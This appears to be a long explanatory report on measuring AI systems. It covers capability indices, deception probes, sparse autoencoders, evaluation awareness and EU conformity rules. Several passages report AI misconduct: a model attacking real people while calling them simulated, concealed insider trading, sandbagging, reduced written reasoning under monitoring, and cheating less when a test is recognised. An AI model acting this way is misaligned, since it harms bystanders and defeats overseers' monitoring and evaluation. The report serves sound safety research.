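Results are also hard to compare over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so this year's best systems rarely share a useful test with those of four years ago. A model from the years between can link the two if it was evaluated on both the old test and the new one.

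Suppose an early model scores 50% on an old test and a later one scores 88%. The odds of a right answer are 1 to 1 for the early model and about 7.3 to 1 for the later one. On a scale of the natural logarithm of the odds, which the mixed model also uses, the later model is about 2 units higher. On a new, harder test, the later model scores 27% and a recent one scores 73%, a difference of about 2 more units. If a unit means the same on both tests, the recent model is about 4 units above the early one, although they never took the same test. The recent model would score about 98% on the old test, so that test could hardly distinguish it from a better model.

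The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends this idea to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its formula resembles the mixed model that NIST recommends, with whole benchmarks in place of questions:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* describes how steeply scores rise with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores.

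These scores determine the order of the models and the relative distances between them, but not the numbers on the scale. Epoch AI set those numbers by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, as it explains in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The Celsius scale began in a similar way, with 0 and 100 assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water.

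If one model has an index value of 174 and another 169, the first is not "3% more capable", because the index has no unit and its zero point is arbitrary. The five-point gap is meaningful when converted back into test scores. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 71% for the first model and 60% for the second. For an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and the same slope, it predicts 97% and 95%. The gap is also a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the index.

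The uncertainties determine whether the gap shows a real difference between the models. If the errors are independent and each value has an expanded uncertainty of 3 points, E is 1.2 and the models differ. If each expanded uncertainty is 4 points instead, E is 0.9 and the models may not differ.

A metrologist would have several concerns about the index. A model at 174 would be 24 points above the upper anchor, more than the distance between the anchors, so its value would depend heavily on the formula and on the models that link old tests to new ones. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at their fixed points but differed at some other temperatures. Physicists eventually settled such differences with a theory of temperature, but no comparable theory of capability exists.

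The scores that go into the index also come from different sources. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists outside leaderboards and results that developers reported themselves, including results on GSM8K. Singapore's score for one model on GSM8K rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after debugging. With a slope of 0.1, that correction would raise a capability estimate based on GSM8K alone by about 10 points, because small differences near the top of a test correspond to large differences in capability. The estimate for a model with results on many tests would change much less.

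Using the same formula doesn't guarantee comparable values. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for calculating the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and added many of its own private benchmarks. According to the online profile *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results link the two sets of data. Epoch AI also updates its data from time to time, which can change a model's value even when the model stays the same, so anyone quoting an ECI value should give its date.

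### Why this doesn't produce a scale for values

A high ECI value shows that a model can do difficult things, but not whether it will use its abilities honestly or treat people fairly. Someone could instead feed honesty, fairness and safety tests into the same formula and get a number for each model, but it would be hard to decide what that number meant.

The ECI works reasonably well because models that do better on one capability test usually do better on others, but tests of values can conflict. In the earlier fairness example, a program with equal predictive values for two groups had to have unequal false-positive rates. If one test rewards equal predictive values and another rewards equal false-positive rates, a designer can raise the score on one only by lowering it on the other. An average across such tests would depend on how many of each kind it included.

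Low ability can also look like good behaviour. In the third joint exercise, agents sometimes resisted malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, rather than more aware of the danger, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. If the team is right, a scale that counted this resistance as a safety advantage would give models higher scores for poor Farsi.

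The method may still suit narrow behaviours. Testers could rank attacks by how often they succeed and place models on the same scale by how well they resist them, provided that models that withstand hard attacks usually withstand easier ones. The scale should be called "resistance to these attacks", not "safety". A general honesty scale would also need anchors like Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and people would first have to agree that one chatbot is more honest than another.

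## Measuring what happens inside a model

A good score on an honesty test doesn't always reveal why a system behaved well, as with the agents that resisted attacks in Farsi. Suppose a chatbot replies "I don't know" to a question about a rare drug interaction. It may lack the answer, it may have learned in training to reply this way to any question about rare drugs, or it may reply this way because the question looks like part of an honesty test. The tester records the same score in every case, although the chatbot could behave very differently once real patients ask the questions.

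Low scores can also be misleading. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had been trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models did worse on questions about it, but most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Looking inside the model might tell such cases apart. China's guideline calls for research on this. One of the open questions on CAISI's list, which Keller, Steed and Bergman compiled, is when hidden activations allow more reliable measurements than outputs alone.

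### What a laboratory can read

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list passes through dozens of layers, and each layer adds to its values. The layers contain neurons, which each combine many inputs into a single activation. An active neuron adds a fixed pattern to the token's list, in proportion to its activation.

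Nearly all the uncertainty in measuring a model's activations comes from deciding what the numbers mean. Software can copy activations exactly, so reading them adds almost none of the error that a scale or a thermometer would. Running the same text again on the same hardware usually gives almost the same numbers.

A feature is a pattern across many activations that researchers have linked to a concept, such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text, but the model generates it the same way as the answer, so strictly speaking it is an output.

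Anyone can read the activations of an open-weight model, but outside testers usually can't read those of a closed model. They may also see only a summary of the closed model's written reasoning, so they depend on the developer.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. Suppose a laboratory wants to detect when a chatbot gives a false answer although it has the right one. The laboratory starts with 2,000 factual questions that the chatbot normally answers correctly. It asks half of them in the ordinary way and tells the chatbot to answer the other half falsely. For each answer, it saves the activations at one layer, x₁, x₂ and so on. It then looks for weights that make the following sum high for false answers and low for true ones:

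s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A training program starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the errors. The chatbot itself doesn't change.

With only two activations, the weights might be 0.8 and −0.5, with b = −0.2. Activations of 2 and 1 then give s = 0.9, which the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−s), converts to 0.71. This score is only an indication that the answer is deliberately false. It isn't a reliable 71% probability, because half of the training examples were false answers and the share in real use may be far lower. The laboratory still has to choose a threshold, such as 0.9, and count the probe's errors on examples that it didn't use for training.

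Designers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might learn to identify false answers itself. Its results would then reflect the classifier's ability rather than information that the chatbot already represents in an accessible form.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can detect only what its designers have labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It finds recurring patterns without labels, and people name the patterns afterwards.

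Its first half, the encoder, converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature values, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed pattern for each feature, d₁, d₂ and so on. It tries to rebuild the activations by adding these patterns together:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for using features:

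‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty, the feature values can't be negative, and every pattern has length one.

Suppose the decoder has three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. It can rebuild the activations (1.2, 1.6) exactly from the first two patterns, with values of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with a value of 2. The penalty is 2.8λ using the first two patterns and 2λ using the third, so training favours the third. This gives a shorter description, but it isn't evidence that the model itself uses the third pattern.

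Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained. A laboratory therefore couldn't conclude that a state was absent just because no feature for it was active.

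Sparse autoencoders also have a reproducibility problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data, changing only the random starting point. In one large example, only about 30% of the features matched. If two laboratories each train their own autoencoder, they may have no common feature to compare. They could share one published autoencoder instead, but its features would then be a convention, like a hardness scale for steel.

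### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning can be read without a probe, and companies already use it to supervise AI agents. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model reviews another's actions and reasoning. The reasoning is useful for measurement only if it reflects what produces the behaviour.

A model's written reasoning may leave out most of its work. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Monitoring can also change how much reasoning a model writes down. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

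A model's written reasoning can also misstate why it acted. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An evaluator who relied only on the reasoning would have recorded a factual mistake and missed the more serious possibility that the model attacked despite recognizing the harm.

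In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Written reasoning that reveals a problem can therefore be good evidence of it, but finding no problem in the reasoning is weaker evidence that none exists.

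### From a reading to a measurement

A probe's score becomes a measurement only after several kinds of work that training the probe doesn't include.

| Requirement | What it means for the probe described above |
|---|---|
| A defined measurand | "False answers to questions that the model normally answers correctly", not "deception" |
| Cases with known truth | Answers for which the laboratory can establish whether the state was present |
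| Calibration | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, each with its uncertainty |
| Proof that it doesn't track something else | Low scores for fiction, honest mistakes and truthful discussion of lying |
| A causal check | Changing the activations that the probe reads changes the answers as predicted |
| Transfer | The same error rates on new topics, languages and model versions, or a new calibration for each |

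Cases where the truth is known are the hardest to obtain. A laboratory can tell a chatbot to lie and be fairly sure that it did, but obeying that instruction may look different inside the model from misleading a user unprompted. Medical tests have a similar problem, since processed serum can give different results from patients' blood. Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see whether an auditor finds it. Shone and Dunlap did this and found that looking at individual neurons helped. But a deliberately trained behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

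The probe may also have learned to detect the instruction to lie. To check, the laboratory can include cases in which the chatbot is told to lie but answers truthfully. If the score stays high, the probe is tracking the instruction. Tests on new questions with the same instruction wouldn't reveal this, however many the laboratory used.

Some apparent discoveries are due to chance. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and sparse autoencoders can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Suppose a laboratory searches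 34 million features for ones that are more active during lies, and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 10,000. It will find about 3,400 such features even if none has anything to do with lying.

A network with random weights can serve as a blank, as a sample without the substance being measured does in chemistry. If a probe works nearly as well on the random network as on the trained model, its results probably reflect the wording of the text rather than what the model learned. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to test each explanation against serious alternatives and to state its uncertainty.

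Even a probe that passes these checks may have found information that the model contains but doesn't use. To test whether the information affects behaviour, researchers can change the activations and observe what the model does. When Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge far above its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. For the lie probe, a laboratory could push the activations in the probe's direction and see whether truthful answers become false. It should also push them equally hard in random directions, since any large disturbance can produce wrong answers.

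### How well deception probes work

One of the most encouraging studies is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using simple examples such as facts the model had to state honestly or dishonestly. They then tested the probes in more realistic scenarios, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on safety tests.

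Researchers often summarise such results with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A probe no better than chance would get 0.5. The probes got between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the scenario. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the best probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

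The 1% false-alarm rate comes from chats unrelated to deception. An honest conversation about fraud might set off the probe more often, so an auditor of financial chatbots would have to measure the rate again.

Later tests were less favourable. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, in seven datasets that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. The three detection methods tested, some of which read the model's internals, systematically missed certain kinds of lie. They did especially badly where the transcript alone couldn't show whether the model was lying, which is where an internal reading would be most useful.

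In December 2025, AISI evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones did. Linear probes showed more promise than methods that used only the models' outputs, but they could also give misleading results.

These studies all used behaviour that researchers had requested, provoked or trained into a model. They show that activations often contain useful information about deception, but nobody can yet state the error rate for detecting it when a new model deceives without researchers inducing it.

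### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the state it detects occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. Of 100,000 conversations, the state is present in 100 and absent in 99,900.

| | State present | State absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

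Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are true. The share is low because the state is rare, not because the probe is faulty. False alarms from even a small percentage of the other conversations far outnumber the true alarms. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5% in a new setting, the share of true alarms falls to about 2%.

The probe can still save an investigator a lot of work. Reading the 1,094 flagged conversations would uncover 95 real cases, whereas reading 1,094 at random would uncover about one. But a regulator shouldn't treat an alarm as a finding that a chatbot lied.

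Estimating how common the state is from the alarms is even harder, because the formula for correcting a grader's errors is unreliable for rare cases. If the false-alarm rate were 1.1% but the laboratory used 1.0%, the formula would give a prevalence of about 0.2%, twice the true figure. To measure the false-alarm rate with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points, the laboratory would need about 10,000 independent conversations in which it knew the state was absent.

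A second probe could remove many false alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two probes that both react to the word "fraud" will raise the same false alarms.

### When a model recognises the test

Some AI models recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This threatens construct validity because the test may measure how a model behaves under examination, when the requirement concerns how it behaves in use.

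Three recent figures for Anthropic's models show how easily different measurands can become confused.

| Figure | Model | What evaluators counted |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release version | Runs of one AISI test in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated |
| 43% | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which internal readings connected test recognition to a choice the model made |
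| 29% | Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which internal readings suggested that the model considered it might be in a test |

The 96% comes from AISI's December 2026 post, as reported by ifeng. A model can consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave as usual, so this figure doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour in 96% of runs. The 29%, from the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*, concerns an older model. The evaluators counted different things in different tests, so the three figures can't show how much test recognition has grown.

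Anthropic's 43% can be compared with the 36%, 35% and 32% it reported for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice.

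The judge and the investigator can both make mistakes, so the 43% needs calibration too. If the procedure had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the corrected share would be 47%. With 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, it would be 22%. Choosing between these figures would require transcripts for which the truth is already known, and it is unclear where those would come from.

Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", so a count based on written reasoning would miss some cases. The company also acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the safety of its models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction, and so gives readers no way to adjust the other results.

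One way to estimate the effect is to run the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

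An agent's ability to recognise tests could cause a large error in measurements of its behaviour. Suppose an agent cheats in 34% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 7% when it does. If it recognises the test in 96% of runs, the laboratory will measure a cheating rate of 8%.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns it associated with being tested, and the model's behaviour became slightly worse. This is better evidence than a correlation if the patterns represent test recognition and little else.

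AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise evaluations. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models and suspects that changes in training caused this. Better training and better recognition of tests would both lower the rate of bad behaviour in an ordinary test, so repeating that test can't show which one is responsible.

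Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Mythos 5 called real people simulated, so a model could reason the same way while causing real harm. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

### Do neurons have stable meanings?

Measurement would be easier if each neuron had one lasting meaning. Laboratories could then read the neurons directly instead of training a probe or an autoencoder, and everyone with the same model would have the same instrument. For years most researchers thought this was impossible, because many neurons respond to several unrelated subjects. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones.

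*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, argues that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and modern models, but the two projects also used different criteria.

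The meaning of "one job" is an example of definitional uncertainty. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata sees this as one job with offshoots, but someone who counts the weak responses may see several jobs. Cammarata says that the percentage depends on such thresholds and shouldn't be taken as precise.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer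 of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure and Cammarata's 90% support the same view, but they don't confirm each other because the first counts cases and the second counts poles.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders. Cammarata's colleagues report similar evidence from another Qwen model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A judge model that read a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

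Random text is an easy comparison, though. The description "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from most others, but it may not predict how the neuron responds to Utah. Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron that occasionally also responds to tornadoes, and acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. A rare second meaning hardly affects an average accuracy of 95%, but if the neuron is used to detect a rare state, that meaning could cause most of the alarms.

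The critics doubt how far the results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 92.2% comes from a single model. It repeats the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error and counting the neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. An auditor of a large model would therefore have far more to examine at each step. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the methods work on closed models with unpublished designs, though at least some of the methods probably do.

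There is now strong evidence that many neurons in the open models studied so far have readable meanings, but that doesn't mean a laboratory can measure something like honesty directly from them. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact in a model usually requires changing many neurons, and something as complicated as deception may be spread across even more. When they used neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For now, neurons seem more useful for finding out what a probe responds to than for replacing it. Neuron numbers also don't carry over between models, so laboratories would need to identify and test the relevant neurons again for each new model.

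### What a national standard could specify today

No institute could yet write a sound standard for measuring a model's honesty from its activations, because nobody has a large set of reliably labelled examples of unprompted deception. Institutes could still standardise how laboratories build, test and report probes for narrower states.

Such a standard could require a laboratory to name the narrow state its probe detects, and to record the model version, the hardware settings, and the layer and tokens the probe reads. It could also require the laboratory to fix the probe's weights and threshold before the final test. The test cases should include difficult negatives, such as honest talk about lying, and the blanks should include a random network. If the laboratory claims that the state influences behaviour, it should have to publish an intervention that supports the claim.

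A report on the probe for false answers might then read: "With version 4.1 and the threshold fixed in advance, the probe flagged 950 of 1,000 instructed false answers (95.0% ± 1.4 points) and 100 of 10,000 truthful ones (1.0% ± 0.2 points). If 1 answer in 1,000 is false in this sense, about 9% of flagged answers will be false." The intervals assume that the questions are independent. The report should give separate figures for each language and type of conversation, and these figures should be considered out of date once the developer changes the model.

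The standard could require laboratories to run behavioural tests in pairs, with and without clues that the situation is a test, and to report the difference next to the main result. A large difference would show that the main result is unreliable, but a small one wouldn't prove that the model behaves the same way in use, because it might recognise both versions as tests.

An institute could also distribute an open-weight model, a set of labelled transcripts and a finished probe with its expected scores. Every laboratory should be able to reproduce those scores almost exactly, so a laboratory that was reading the wrong layer would find out at once. With closed models, the developer would have to run the software, but an outside laboratory could choose the cases and keep their labels secret until the developer handed over the scores.

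## Using measurements to decide conformity

A regulator deciding whether to approve a chatbot has to turn a result such as "4.2% dangerous answers, ± 1.0 points" into a yes or a no. Someone first has to state a requirement and then decide how to treat results close to the limit. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide to this problem, gives the example of a grocery scale that must show between 999.5 g and 1,000.5 g with a standard 1 kg weight on it. The shop scale in the first section showed 1,002 g, so it would clearly fail, but a reading closer to the limit would be harder to judge.

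### From a limit to a verdict

A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, for instance in a law or a contract. In measurement, it is usually a limit on a quantity. Suppose a regulator requires that no more than 5% of a medicines chatbot's answers be dangerous. A laboratory measures 4.2%, with an expanded uncertainty of 1.0 percentage points (a standard uncertainty of 0.5).

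JCGM distinguishes the limit on the true value, here 5%, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. A decision rule is a documented rule for taking the uncertainty into account when accepting or rejecting an item. Under simple acceptance, the two limits are the same, so the chatbot passes with 4.2%. Under guarded acceptance, the acceptance limit is stricter than the limit on the true value, and the gap between them is the guard band. A common choice is a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty. The acceptance limit is then 5.0 − 1.0 = 4.0%, and the chatbot doesn't pass.

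If the errors follow a normal curve and the laboratory had no earlier information about the chatbot, the probability that it meets the requirement is

Φ((5.0 − 4.2)/0.5) = Φ(1.6) = 94.5%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The chance that the chatbot breaks the limit is therefore 5.5%. For a chatbot measured at exactly 4.0%, this chance would be 2.3%. At exactly 5.0%, which simple acceptance still allows, it would be 50%. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence would set the acceptance limit at 4.18%, and the chatbot would just miss it.

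Guarded rejection puts the acceptance limit on the lenient side, here at 6.0%, so that a failure is strong evidence of a violation. JCGM's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. A regulator might use the same approach before ordering a product off the market.

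The table shows how often chatbots with different true failure rates would pass under each rule, with the same standard uncertainty of 0.5 points.

| True failure rate | Meets the 5% limit? | Simple acceptance (up to 5.0%) | Guarded acceptance (up to 4.0%) | Guarded rejection (up to 6.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Yes | 99.9% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 4.5% | Yes | 84% | 16% | 99.9% |
| 5.5% | No | 16% | 0.1% | 84% |
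| 6.5% | No | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 16% |

Practice varies among laboratories. According to ILAC guidance published by IECEx, a certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, ISO/IEC 17025 acknowledges that no single rule suits every kind of test. The testing company TÜV Rheinland uses simple acceptance by default. When it does, it neither considers the uncertainty nor states it in the report, according to its *Decision Rule*. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, takes a stricter view. Its *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) explains why simple acceptance criteria can't define a valid decision rule on their own.

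One remedy is to cap the uncertainty. JCGM reports that regulators in legal metrology have combined simple acceptance with a requirement that the expanded uncertainty be no more than a third of the largest permitted error. If sampling is the only source of uncertainty, the 4.2% result corresponds to about 1,600 independent questions. Capping the expanded uncertainty at 0.5 points would require about 6,400.

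The company can also pay for more questions to narrow the guard band. With about 2,500 questions, the expanded uncertainty would fall to 0.8 points, and a result of 4.2% would just pass. The new results must be added to the old ones, because a company that is allowed to start again and submit its best result can pass by luck. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is 5.5%. Under simple acceptance, it has a 16% chance of passing one test but a 58% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. With the guard band, the chance of passing at least one of five is below 1%.

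JCGM's worked methods cover a single quantity with an essentially unique true value, but an AI system often has to meet several requirements at once. If it has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements, the chance that it meets all ten is about 60%. A guard band allows only for measurement error, so it doesn't help define "dangerous".

### Who bears the errors

Accepting a chatbot that breaks the limit harms patients. Rejecting one that meets it costs the company sales, and may also harm patients who would have got better advice from the chatbot than they get now. A guard band makes one of these errors less likely but the other more likely.

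The right balance depends on how bad each error is. Accepting the chatbot makes sense if

(chance it breaks the limit) × (harm of wrongly accepting it) < (chance it meets the limit) × (harm of wrongly rejecting it)

The chatbot has a 94.5% chance of meeting the requirement and a 5.5% chance of failing it, so the regulator should accept it unless wrongful acceptance is more than about 17 times as harmful as wrongful rejection. A laboratory can supply the two chances but has no special knowledge of the harms. JCGM accordingly describes the choice of tolerance limits and acceptance limits as "business or policy decisions".

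Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk" because the producer and the user of the result agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions. This works for a factory buying steel rods, but with a medicines chatbot, the company and the hospital can agree to share a risk that falls mostly on patients, who had no part in the agreement.

A regulator should therefore fix the measurand, the limit and the decision rule before anyone runs the test, after hearing from patients and doctors as well as companies. But publishing the limit can lead to more wrong decisions. JCGM points out that these are more common when a production process makes many items close to the limit, as happens when a developer keeps adjusting its chatbot until the measured rate drops just below 5%.

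### Testing a product and auditing a company

A certificate can concern a product or the organisation behind it, and buyers easily confuse the two. Four ISO/IEC standards are relevant.

| Standard | Whom it applies to | What meeting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The laboratory is competent to produce valid results |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | The body is competent and impartial when it issues product certificates |
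| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | The organisation has a system for managing its AI work |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | The auditors are competent to judge such a system |

For the medicines chatbot, a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 could measure the 4.2%. A certification body working under ISO/IEC 17065 could then compare that result with the product requirements and issue a certificate. An auditor working under ISO/IEC 42006 would instead check whether the company has assessed the risks of dangerous advice, given someone responsibility for them, set objectives, kept records and corrected the problems it found.

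An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines a company's management system and doesn't measure how often its chatbot gives dangerous answers. The standard contains no failure rate that a chatbot must meet. A company might set a target of no more than 20% dangerous answers, measure 18%, record the result and plan improvements. Its management system could conform to the standard even though nearly one answer in five was dangerous, although an auditor might challenge the target.

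A test covers one version under stated conditions. Audits are still useful because they assess the management system, and a good one should also catch faults in later versions. A buyer has reason to ask for both a test and an audit, and to read the scope printed on each certificate.

### The EU AI Act's conformity system

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices. Several of these requirements call for measurement. Article 9 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Article 10 requires the data to have suitable statistical properties and to be examined for bias. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, and instructions for use that state the accuracy and the metrics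 used to measure it. Article 12 requires logs to ensure "traceability", which here means record traceability.

The Act sets no general failure rate or decision rule. The provider chooses the thresholds, which the authorities can challenge. In many cases the provider also carries out the assessment.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the dates and some of the procedures. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply. The table combines the amendments with the unchanged parts of the Act. A notified body is an independent assessor designated by a member state.

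| Type of system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

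If the medicines chatbot counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, it belongs in the last row. The law covering their product sometimes allows manufacturers in that row to avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Under the amendment, they can do this only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible in most cases for any third-party assessment the AI Act requires before sale, although the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies. The amendment also moved machinery into the group of products, including cars and aircraft, to which most of the Act doesn't apply directly.

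Harmonised standards are meant to turn these general requirements into something an engineer can follow. European standards bodies write these documentary standards at the Commission's request. Before citing one in the Official Journal, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A system that meets a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

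Work on the standards is late. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations responsible, gave it to a joint committee called JTC 21. The original deadline was April 2025, but the Commission moved it to August 2026, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. In the preamble to its amending regulation, the EU says that delayed standards and slow preparations in member states helped make compliance a heavier burden than expected.

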